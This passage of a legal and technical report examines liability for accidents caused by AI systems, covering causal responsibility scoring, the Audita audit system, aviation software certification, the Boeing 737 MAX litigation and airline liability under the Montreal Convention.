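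The calculation can also conflict with the rules of proof. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches one, at a cost of $300. The chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying is one in three, so they suggest that the damage is $100. A court applying the ordinary civil standard of proof would award nothing, because Glenn would probably have caught the cold anyway.

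### Audita, a system for auditing accidents

*Audita*, published in August, presents the most complete attempt to apply these ideas (Du and Chen, 2026). The system is designed for a factory where AI models plan the work and send commands to robots under human supervision. If a robot injures someone, Audita is meant to determine whose commands or omissions caused the injury.

1. Everyone who sends a command, human or machine, signs it cryptographically. Each message also names the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. The system seals the record at regular intervals, so nobody can change or delete a message unnoticed.
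2. The operator defines the harm, for example a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
3. Audita traces the messages that led to the harm and builds a causal model from them. Each message is a variable, and so is each message that someone had a duty to send but didn't, such as an order to halt.
4. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.
5. It scores the rest with a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, in which the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. The score is 1 divided by the number of variables changed or held. The three protections would still score 1/2 each, because the investigator has to change two of them together.
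6. It runs the incident again without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

The result for each party lists its duties, whether it breached them, its causal score and the harm done. Under Audita, a party is culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the harm. Suppose a sensor detects a person entering the robot's area, the supervisor fails to order a halt, and the robot continues with a command that was proper when issued. The command and the missing halt order both have a causal score of 1, but only the supervisor is culpable.

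A party can also breach a duty without causing harm. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off, but the aircraft goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a part. The paper suggests that the pilot might deserve to lose his licence, while whoever caused the deaths might deserve prison.

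### How well Audita worked

In one test, Du and Chen had a team of language models solve school mathematics problems, planted faults in the process, and compared methods for working out which models were responsible for wrong answers. On their measure of error, where 0 is perfect, the version of Audita meant for real use scored 0.159, the best rival method scored 0.223, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.589.

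They also simulated factory accidents with structures planned in advance, including accidents with two sufficient causes and accidents due to an omission. Audita made no errors on these, while the best language-model judges averaged 0.303. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models blamed somebody in every run, even though "none" was an available answer.

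Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with separate software, but from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that it applies the definition correctly. The test did not check whether the definition matches what a judge or an injured worker would call responsibility.

When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 attempts, but forgeries had no effect on the signed record. Insiders with valid signatures were harder to stop. In 600 simulated incidents, they arranged events so that a party who had followed every rule became a genuine cause of the harm, with a score of 1. Audita never found that party culpable, because the party had breached no duty.

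Du and Chen are open about the limits:

- All the evidence comes from simulations or software, with no physical robots.
- Exact reruns need frozen AI models and controlled conditions. With a model that the operator rents over the internet, the results are only statistical.
- Audita can't detect influence outside the recorded messages. When 31% of the coordination took place elsewhere, it missed 0.157 of the responsibility.
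- It needs a moment when the harm occurs, so it can't handle damage that builds up gradually.
- Computing time roughly doubles with each extra candidate cause, from about a second for 8 to a minute for 14. At that rate, 30 would take nearly seven weeks.

Du and Chen based their simulated accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none involved two causes that were each enough to cause the accident alone. In every accident with several failures, the failures had to combine to cause it. The ordinary but-for test usually works in such cases, so the more elaborate definition may matter less often in factories than its prominence in the research suggests. It could matter more often for aircraft, which have several backups for most functions.

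### Responsibility among several agents

Other researchers have found problems with the scores when several people or machines act in turn. Suppose one company had supplied all three of the airliner's protections. Under Audita's formula, it would score 1 if two had failed but 1/2 if all three had, so the additional failure would lower its responsibility score. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes scoring methods meant to prevent this.

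Triantafyllou and colleagues also question the definition of a cause. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote, and the victim survives. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the antidote a cause of the survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without it. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this sort of problem changed the players' responsibility scores, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method. Triantafyllou and colleagues also warn that when a system behaves partly at random, different causal models can fit its behaviour equally well but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. An expert's model could therefore match every recorded flight and still be wrong about how a flight would have gone if something had been done differently.

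Datta and colleagues look for combinations of actions instead of assigning scores. In their main example, a computer user trusts a security key if at least two of three online notaries vouch for it, and all three falsely do. Their method finds three separate causes, each treating a different notary's answer as unnecessary. For the airliner, a similar list would show that any two of the suppliers' failures were enough. A judge might find that easier to use than a score of 1/2.

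Another difficulty is that the score doesn't reflect what each person is able to do. The airliner's pilot scores 1 whether there are six seconds to react or a minute. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) is an attempt to take each party's capabilities into account when assigning responsibility.

### What a court still has to decide

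A court deciding a negligence claim needs to know what duties each party had. Audita checks conduct against duties that someone has written as precise rules. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the rules therefore has great influence over who is blamed. A manufacturer could write narrow duties for itself and broad ones for the supervisor.

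Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a party that followed its registered duties culpable, but the law does not guarantee this. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* followed the usual practice of their industry and were still found negligent. Much carelessness, such as Uber's decision to put one person in each test car instead of two, also happens long before an accident and leaves no trace in a log of commands.

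Determining legal cause also requires judgement. Halpern gives the example of Anne, who negligently spills petrol that Bob then sets alight with a cigarette. Anne is a legal cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but normally not if he lit it on purpose. The equations are the same in both cases, so a basic causal model can't distinguish them.

The scores also don't show who should bear a risk. Strict liability can make even a careful supplier pay, and the supplier's score doesn't help decide whether it should. If the Florida jury was right in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver and Tesla would both score 1, so the scores would not support assigning 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

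### The case for using the models anyway

Researchers who work on these methods have replies to most of these objections. Halpern describes a version of the causal model that includes norms. The modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and the investigator may compare the accident only with situations at least as normal as the accident itself. Normality can depend on how often something happens, on morality or on legal standards. For example, a seat belt that breaks can be a cause of a death if it was below the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the cause is the force of the crash. Halpern says the same approach can distinguish the careless Bob from the malicious one.

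This could help the airliner's pilot. If hardly anyone could have recovered in six seconds, a recovery is less normal than what happened, and the pilot's failure no longer counts as a cause. But somebody has to decide the ranking, and the parties may dispute which one is right. Halpern admits that a modeller could use the ranking to make any claim of causation false.

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, say they don't want to replace judges and write that "legal proceedings cannot be mechanized". They imagine someone leaving a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase and returning to find the vase broken. The robot may have hit it, or a cat may have come in through the window and broken it. Their system would use the robot's log to list possible causes, and a judge would interpret the list. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021),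 in *Designing Accountable Systems*, add that the debate about what accountability should mean belongs to fields such as sociology and political science, not computer science.

Du and Chen likewise describe Audita's findings as an input for courts and insurers, not a division of legal liability. This claim is more modest than the one in their abstract, where they promise to turn the question of blame "from an argument about logs into a calculation over evidence".

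A modest use of causal models is still worthwhile. A court could ask each side's expert for a causal model and compare the two. In the airliner case, the experts might disagree only on whether a trained pilot would have recovered. Simulator tests could help to settle that. If the experts agreed on that too, the judge could spend the hearing on whether a careful airline would have provided the training.

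## Whether certification settles liability

The manufacturer in the landing accident can argue in its defence, without a causal model, that the authority examined and approved the aircraft. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. How much that finding should count in court depends largely on what the regulator examined, and regulators examine a great deal when they certify conventional aircraft software.

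### How regulators approve aircraft software

Under American and European rules for large airliners, engineers start by classifying failures by their consequences. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more rigorous the work on any software that could cause it.

| Failure class | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
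| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The last figure comes from accident history. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than that, or one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so the limit for each is one in a billion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

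Software is usually approved under the DO-178C standard, which sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. The standard centres on a chain from requirements to code and tests, which an inspector can follow in both directions. For example, an aircraft may have to warn its crew when it is below 500 feet with its wheels up. That requirement leads to a more detailed one, then to a line of code with two conditions, then to tests. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here. The alarm should sound when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stay silent when it is high with its wheels up or low with its wheels down. If the inspector finds code that no requirement explains, the developer has to justify it or remove it.

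An inspector who follows the whole chain from requirements to code learns that the code does everything the requirements specify and nothing more. The requirements can still be dangerous, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Regulators rely on this chain because testing alone can't establish such a low failure rate. If a system fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a system at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

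e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/*λ* = 3 billion hours

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours a year and would need a century to reach the required 3 billion. If the system failed once during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, or 158 years. A change to the software could mean restarting the count.

A thousand simulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, would finish in about three and a half years. But the result would not cover conditions nobody had thought to simulate, such as the new taxiway lights.

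In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about conventional software. DO-178C is consistent with it. The standard assigns no failure rate to software, and a developer that meets every level A objective has not shown a rate of one in a billion. The developer has evidence that competent people looked for mistakes systematically and that other people checked much of the work. Regulators accept this evidence for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Their acceptance is a judgement, though decades of service support it.

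### Why learned models break the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why a trained model doesn't fit this system. The model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements, so an inspector can't trace the numbers inside the landing model back to any particular requirement.

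Test coverage also means little for a neural network. Engineers measure how much of an ordinary program their tests have run, because an untested branch could contain a mistake. In a neural network, every input exercises every artificial neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. The model may also behave slightly differently when engineers move it from the powerful computers on which they trained it to the small ones on board.

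The US Federal Aviation Administration's web page *Technical Discipline* states that assuring the safety of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, sets requirements for the data, and checks that the images cover those conditions. It trains the model, tests it on separate data, and measures how well it performs on noisy and unfamiliar input. It then freezes the model, moves it to the aircraft's computer, and shows that the move has not degraded its performance. The developer must also document every step, so that an investigator can trace each version to the data that produced it.

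In the landing accident, a data requirement that listed types of airport lighting might have exposed the gap before anyone flew. As with DO-178C, the evidence concerns how carefully people worked, but here it isn't backed by decades of service.

Engineers can also design the rest of the aircraft so that one model's mistake is not enough to cause a crash. Suppose two models each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But if 1% of the failures affect both models at once, because they learned from similar images, joint failures occur about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often.

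Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried out a different kind of argument on a system close to the one in the landing accident. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, and they assumed that it was level A. Instead of ticking off a fixed list of objectives, the developer has to argue that the product has three properties:

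- Intent: the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest to establish for a trained model because nobody can list everything the model has learned. The FAA sponsored the research but has not adopted the method as policy, and Paul and colleagues accept that it needs more work.

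### The unfinished rules for machine learning

Machine learning has no finished equivalent of DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE International, is writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in late October 2026 the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

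In November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act by proposing general specifications for AI that assists people or works alongside them (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Comments closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

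In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which is technical guidance, not law. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that can operate with no human present. The consultation ended on 12 August.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It has no special rule for machine learning, and agrees with each applicant on what evidence is sufficient. Its main document is the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and with models that stop learning before they enter service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, and wants designers and developers to be accountable. The FAA worries that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on how a developer builds a model, and thinks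 regulators should instead measure how the finished model performs.

That disagreement could matter in court. A record of careful development helps a manufacturer answer a negligence claim, but measurements of the finished model's errors are more useful for deciding whether the product was defective.

### What machine learning may do in flight

Very little AI has been certified for use in aircraft so far. The best-documented case is a cockpit aid from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot is free to ignore the recommendation. Collins chose it as a test case because it is only level D, the category for software whose failure would have a minor effect on safety. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how the company can show that the network meets the rules, but that agreement does not put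 the aid into service.

Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that spots other aircraft for pilots of small planes. The company expected approval by early 2025. That summer, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told the journalist Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA, which again is not yet a certified product.

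Experimental aircraft have gone much further than passenger aircraft in using machine learning. In 2023 the US Air Force let machine-learning agents fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board. Such aircraft carry no passengers and go through a different approval process.

The landing-guidance system in the accident would almost certainly be level A, since steering an airliner onto a taxiway can kill everyone on board. As of 2025, EASA would initially accept only applications with no learned component at level A or B, so European regulators would not yet issue the certificate in this report's example. Once such a certificate exists, manufacturers will certainly rely on it in court.

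### What a certificate proves in court

Compliance with safety rules is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but it rarely settles liability. The American Restatement of 1998 treats a product that breaks a safety rule as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. If the product complies, a court may consider that but still find a defect. English judges take a similar approach. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about an artificial hip that broke, the judge said regulatory approval could be powerful evidence that a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but was not an automatic defence.

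Courts are cautious about treating certification as settling liability because regulators usually set a minimum and because rules fall behind what careful companies know. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were held liable for lacking working radios, although they had broken no rule about them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and under the federal car safety statute, compliance does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Tesla therefore could not have escaped the Florida verdict merely by showing that its car met federal standards.

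A certificate deserves more weight when the authority examined the risk that led to the harm. If the authority had studied how the landing model performed under unusual lighting and accepted a small risk, the manufacturer could fairly argue that an expert body had already considered that risk. But the manufacturer's evidence did not cover unusual lighting, so the authority never considered the risk.

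### When approval blocks a claim

In a few situations, government involvement does defeat a liability claim. Under the American doctrine of pre-emption, for example, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including state product liability rules.

In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full review, and the statute barred states from adding different requirements. The Supreme Court held that a jury's finding of defect would amount to such a requirement, so the claim failed. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed a claim over a pacemaker that reached the market after a shorter review, in which the agency mainly checked whether it resembled an existing device.

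Aircraft designers generally have no such protection. In *Sikkelee v Precision Airmotive*, the widow of a pilot killed in a Cessna blamed the design of the engine's carburettor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that FAA approval of a design does not by itself displace state law. The manufacturer then argued that it could not lawfully have changed an approved design. The same court rejected that argument in 2018, because the company could have asked for permission and there was no clear evidence that the FAA would have refused.

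Developers of learned models will probably want to use the same argument, because a manufacturer can't retrain a certified, frozen model for new taxiway lights without the authority's approval. Under the reasoning in *Sikkelee*, the manufacturer would have to show that the authority would have refused the change. It would be in a weak position if it had never applied, but might have a better argument if the crash happened while its application was pending.

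The government contractor defence covers equipment made for the United States government. It comes from *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

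1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Civil certification doesn't qualify, because the FAA approves airliners but does not order them built to its own design. Even for a military drone, the first condition could be hard to meet. If the Air Force asked for a model that recognises runways 99.99% of the time, it specified a result and left the design to the training process. The developer would have a stronger case if the government had also approved the training data, the tests and the known failures.

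The EU directive gives manufacturers a defence when a product is defective because it complied with the law, but only if the law compelled the defect. For example, if a regulation required every landing system to follow the airport's radio beam even when the camera showed a truck ahead, a manufacturer that obeyed could use the defence. It doesn't cover a manufacturer that met a minimum standard but could have done better, or one that chose an optional method of showing compliance, such as DO-178C.

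Victims can seldom recover damages from the certifying authority instead. After a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 killed 123 people near Paris in 1973, the airline and the victims' families sued the United States for certifying the aircraft. In *United States v Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the FAA's decision to rely on spot checks was a policy choice that courts could not review in a damages claim. English law protects certifiers less. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to the passenger injured in it.

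### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had approved flight-control software, and all of it was conventional.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At steep angles the engines produce extra lift, which made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require a steadily heavier pull. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, and again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement.

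MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle of the airflow. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. If the rating had been "catastrophic", the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

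On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. The FAA then reminded airlines how to switch off the tail's electric motor. Its analysts estimated in December that without a fix the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the motor but couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. When they switched it back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

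MCAS did what its requirements specified, but there were mistakes in those requirements and in the hazard rating behind them. A developer could have traced every line of the code to a requirement and still delivered a dangerous aircraft. The redesigned system compares both sensors and acts only once for each event. American courts look for this sort of feasible alternative in a design defect case.

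#### How Boeing came to certify its own work

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

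Delegation makes sense in principle, because the people who designed a system usually understand it best. But when a manufacturer cites the certificate as independent evidence of care, it may be citing its own employees' findings. The gap in knowledge between developers and regulators will be even larger for learned models. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the employees who act on its behalf.

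#### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the regulator, not with causing deaths. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Department of Justice alleged in January 2021 that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms. Boeing also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines.

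Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. He had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. In November 2016 he found out in a simulator that the system now worked at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

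The case against the company went on for four more years. Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, recalled that a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight two days before Boeing's three-year term was due to end. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed:

- May 2024: the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud.
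- December 2024: Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a plea deal in which Boeing would have admitted guilt.
- May 2025: the department agreed not to prosecute, in return for $1.1 billion in payments and improvements.
- November 2025: O'Connor dismissed the charge.

Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. That risk was real after Forkner's acquittal. Some families asked the Fifth Circuit to undo the deal. The court refused in March 2026, holding that prosecutors had respected the families' rights and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported in May that the court would not reconsider.

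The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This explanation suits a case about what Boeing told the FAA, but it leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations. It also fits the Ethiopian crew poorly, since they had tried the published remedy.

#### The civil awards

The civil claims have cost Boeing a great deal of money but have not produced a ruling on certification. In 2021 the company accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in exchange for the families giving up punitive damages. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility in open court in August 2026.

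Juries have therefore decided only how much to award. According to La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026), the first gave $28.45 million to a victim's widower in November 2025, and another gave $49.5 million to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo in May 2026. In August a third gave $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations. Boeing has settled nearly all the other claims confidentially.

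Boeing might have argued that the FAA had approved MCAS, but by then it had admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA. A European-style defence based on compliance with mandatory rules would not have helped either, because although Boeing created MCAS to satisfy a certification rule, no rule required it to rely on one sensor.

### Whether a certified product should be immune

Manufacturers have a respectable argument that courts should not second-guess approved designs. In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the harm from a dangerous design but not its benefits, because the patients who gained from it are not in court. A regulator can weigh both. In the landing case, jurors would see eleven injured passengers but nobody the system had saved. Juries in different states might also fault the same aircraft for opposite reasons, and a manufacturer cannot build a different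 airliner for each state.

The reply is that certification sets an acceptable level of risk but does not settle who pays when harm occurs. Suppose an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each occurring exactly as often as the rules allow, which together cause one crash in 10 million flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 such aircraft flying 30 million hours a year would lose three aircraft a year without breaching the target. If each crash costs $200 million, the annual total is $600 million. That is $20 per flight hour, or about 13 cents an hour for each passenger on a flight carrying 150.

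A regulator may be right to accept those crashes, since the alternative could be no aircraft at all. But everyone who flies benefits, and 13 cents an hour is a small price for compensating three planeloads of victims. Airlines would still owe their passengers compensation under the Montreal Convention, so immunity for manufacturers would mainly shift the loss to airlines and their insurers. In industries without such a convention, the injured person could get nothing.

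The 737 MAX adds the practical objection that a regulator's judgement is only as good as the information it receives. Immunity laws usually try to address this with an exception for companies that misled the regulator. Michigan protected the makers of federally approved drugs on roughly those terms from 1996 to 2024, and then repealed the law. Under such an exception, victims must prove what a company knew and concealed, often before they have seen its documents. Even federal prosecutors failed to convict the one employee they put on trial in the MAX case, although they had to meet the higher criminal standard of proof.

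Texas has a more moderate rule, which presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the harm. A claimant can overturn the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. The rule gives the regulator's work some weight without assuming that the regulator considered everything. The presumption would do little to help the manufacturer in the landing accident unless a federal standard had covered how a camera system should handle unfamiliar lights.

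## Rules that name in advance who must pay

The Texas presumption changes who has to prove what, but the parties still argue after each accident about whether the product was safe enough. A legislature can avoid much of that argument by deciding in advance who must pay. Many countries do this for injuries at work, where the employer or its insurer pays whether or not anyone was careless. For international flights, a 1929 treaty named the airline as the payer, and the Montreal Convention now does the same.

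### An airline passenger's claim

The *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2004) covers international flights, and many countries apply similar rules to domestic ones. Article 17 makes the airline liable if an accident kills or injures a passenger on board or while boarding or leaving the aircraft.

The airline can't avoid liability for damages up to a limit by proving that it was careful, but it can for damages above it. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) sets the limit at 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR) per passenger from 28 December 2024. The SDR is a unit based on several major currencies. In October 2024 the limit was worth about $202,500, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation*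 (2024).

Suppose the flight in the landing accident was international, and one injured passenger lost 500,000 SDR in wages and medical costs.

1. The passenger chooses a court, usually in the airline's home country, at the destination, or in the passenger's own country if the airline flies there. The claim must begin within two years.
2. The passenger proves that the collision happened and caused the injury, and doesn't have to explain why the model chose the taxiway.
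3. The airline owes the first 151,880 SDR. It can reduce this only by proving that the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury.
4. The airline also owes the other 348,120 SDR unless it proves that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. It will struggle to prove either, because it taught crews to leave the system engaged and its pilot pulled up late.
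5. The airline, or the insurer that paid for it, can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the developer.

The treaty bans contract terms that lower the airline's liability and requires countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. In return, passengers can't get punitive damages from the airline. British and American courts have also generally rejected claims for purely psychological harm, so a passenger who escaped the burning truck physically unhurt but had nightmares afterwards might get nothing.

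The Montreal Convention does not cover manufacturers, so claims against companies such as Boeing proceed under national law (Kwak, 2025, *Addressing Non Conformity Under the Montreal Convention*). The passenger could therefore also sue the manufacturer, perhaps for punitive damages, but would have to prove a defect or negligence.

Most countries, including Britain, also make an aircraft's operator or owner strictly liable for harm to people or property on the ground, often up to a financial limit.

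### Whether AI changes much for victims

Some aviation lawyers think AI makes little difference to victims. *It's the robot's fault! Artificial intelligence in the aerospace sector* (Phippard, 2019) argues that victims of air accidents seldom have to prove fault, whether a person or a model made the decision. AI instead complicates the later dispute between the airline and its suppliers, because an unexpected output isn't necessarily wrong, and experts may disagree about whether the training data was at fault.

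Stovold and Wilson (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, because the Convention regulates the airline and not the technology it uses.

Kazakhstan disagreed at ICAO's 2025 assembly. Its paper *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025) argued that the drafters of the existing treaties had assumed a human pilot, and that words such as "carrier" and "accident" might not fit a flight under AI control. Kazakhstan wanted ICAO to work on a new treaty or protocol. ICAO hasn't taken this up, and Stovold and Wilson see no sign that it will before the next ordinary assembly in 2028.

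Kazakhstan's worry about definitions seems exaggerated. The US Supreme Court has defined an accident as an unusual or unexpected event external to the passenger, and an aircraft hitting a fuel truck qualifies whether or not it has a pilot. If a software company sells the ticket and someone else flies the aircraft, the Convention makes both liable.

Step 4 contains a better argument for reform. A pilot is the airline's servant, so a pilot's careless mistake exposes the airline to the whole 500,000 SDR. Software can't be a servant because it isn't a person. If a pilotless airliner made the same mistake and the airline had chosen, maintained and used it carefully, the airline might prove that it wasn't negligent. It would then owe only 151,880 SDR, and the passenger would have to pursue the manufacturer for the rest. The passenger could reply that the developer was the airline's agent, which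 is plausible if the developer was running the system during the flight but less so if it had only sold a component.

Airlines can solve this themselves, because the Convention lets them waive their defences. If they don't, replacing the pilot with software could leave badly injured passengers worse off. The problem is still remote on international routes. Stovold and Wilson note that China issued its first operating certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft in March 2025, but they expect such services to develop domestically first.

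### Drones, air traffic control and suppliers' contracts

Naming the operator works less well when the operator has no money. A hobbyist in Britain can fly a drone weighing less than 20 kg without insurance. If it falls on someone, its owner is strictly liable but may be unable to pay.

Pollastrelli thinks existing Italian rules cover a drone with a remote pilot but are harder to apply to one that flies itself. He suggests using Article 2050 of the Civil Code, under which anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay unless they took every suitable precaution. This would help victims but would leave a careful operator with a defence that British law on ground damage doesn't allow.

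Collisions in the air are another weak point because, as Phippard notes, no strict liability regime governs damage from one aircraft to another. Passengers can still claim from their own airline, but an airline that loses a $100 million aircraft to a stray drone would generally have to prove negligence.

No treaty names a payer for mistakes in air traffic control either. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A conventional collision-avoidance computer told the Russian crew to climb, while a controller working alone for the Swiss company Skyguide told them to descend. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline because controlling that airspace was the state's job. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* recommends changing British law so that companies can provide traffic management to drones.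 As those services take over controllers' work, more airlines and drone operators may be unsure whom to claim from.

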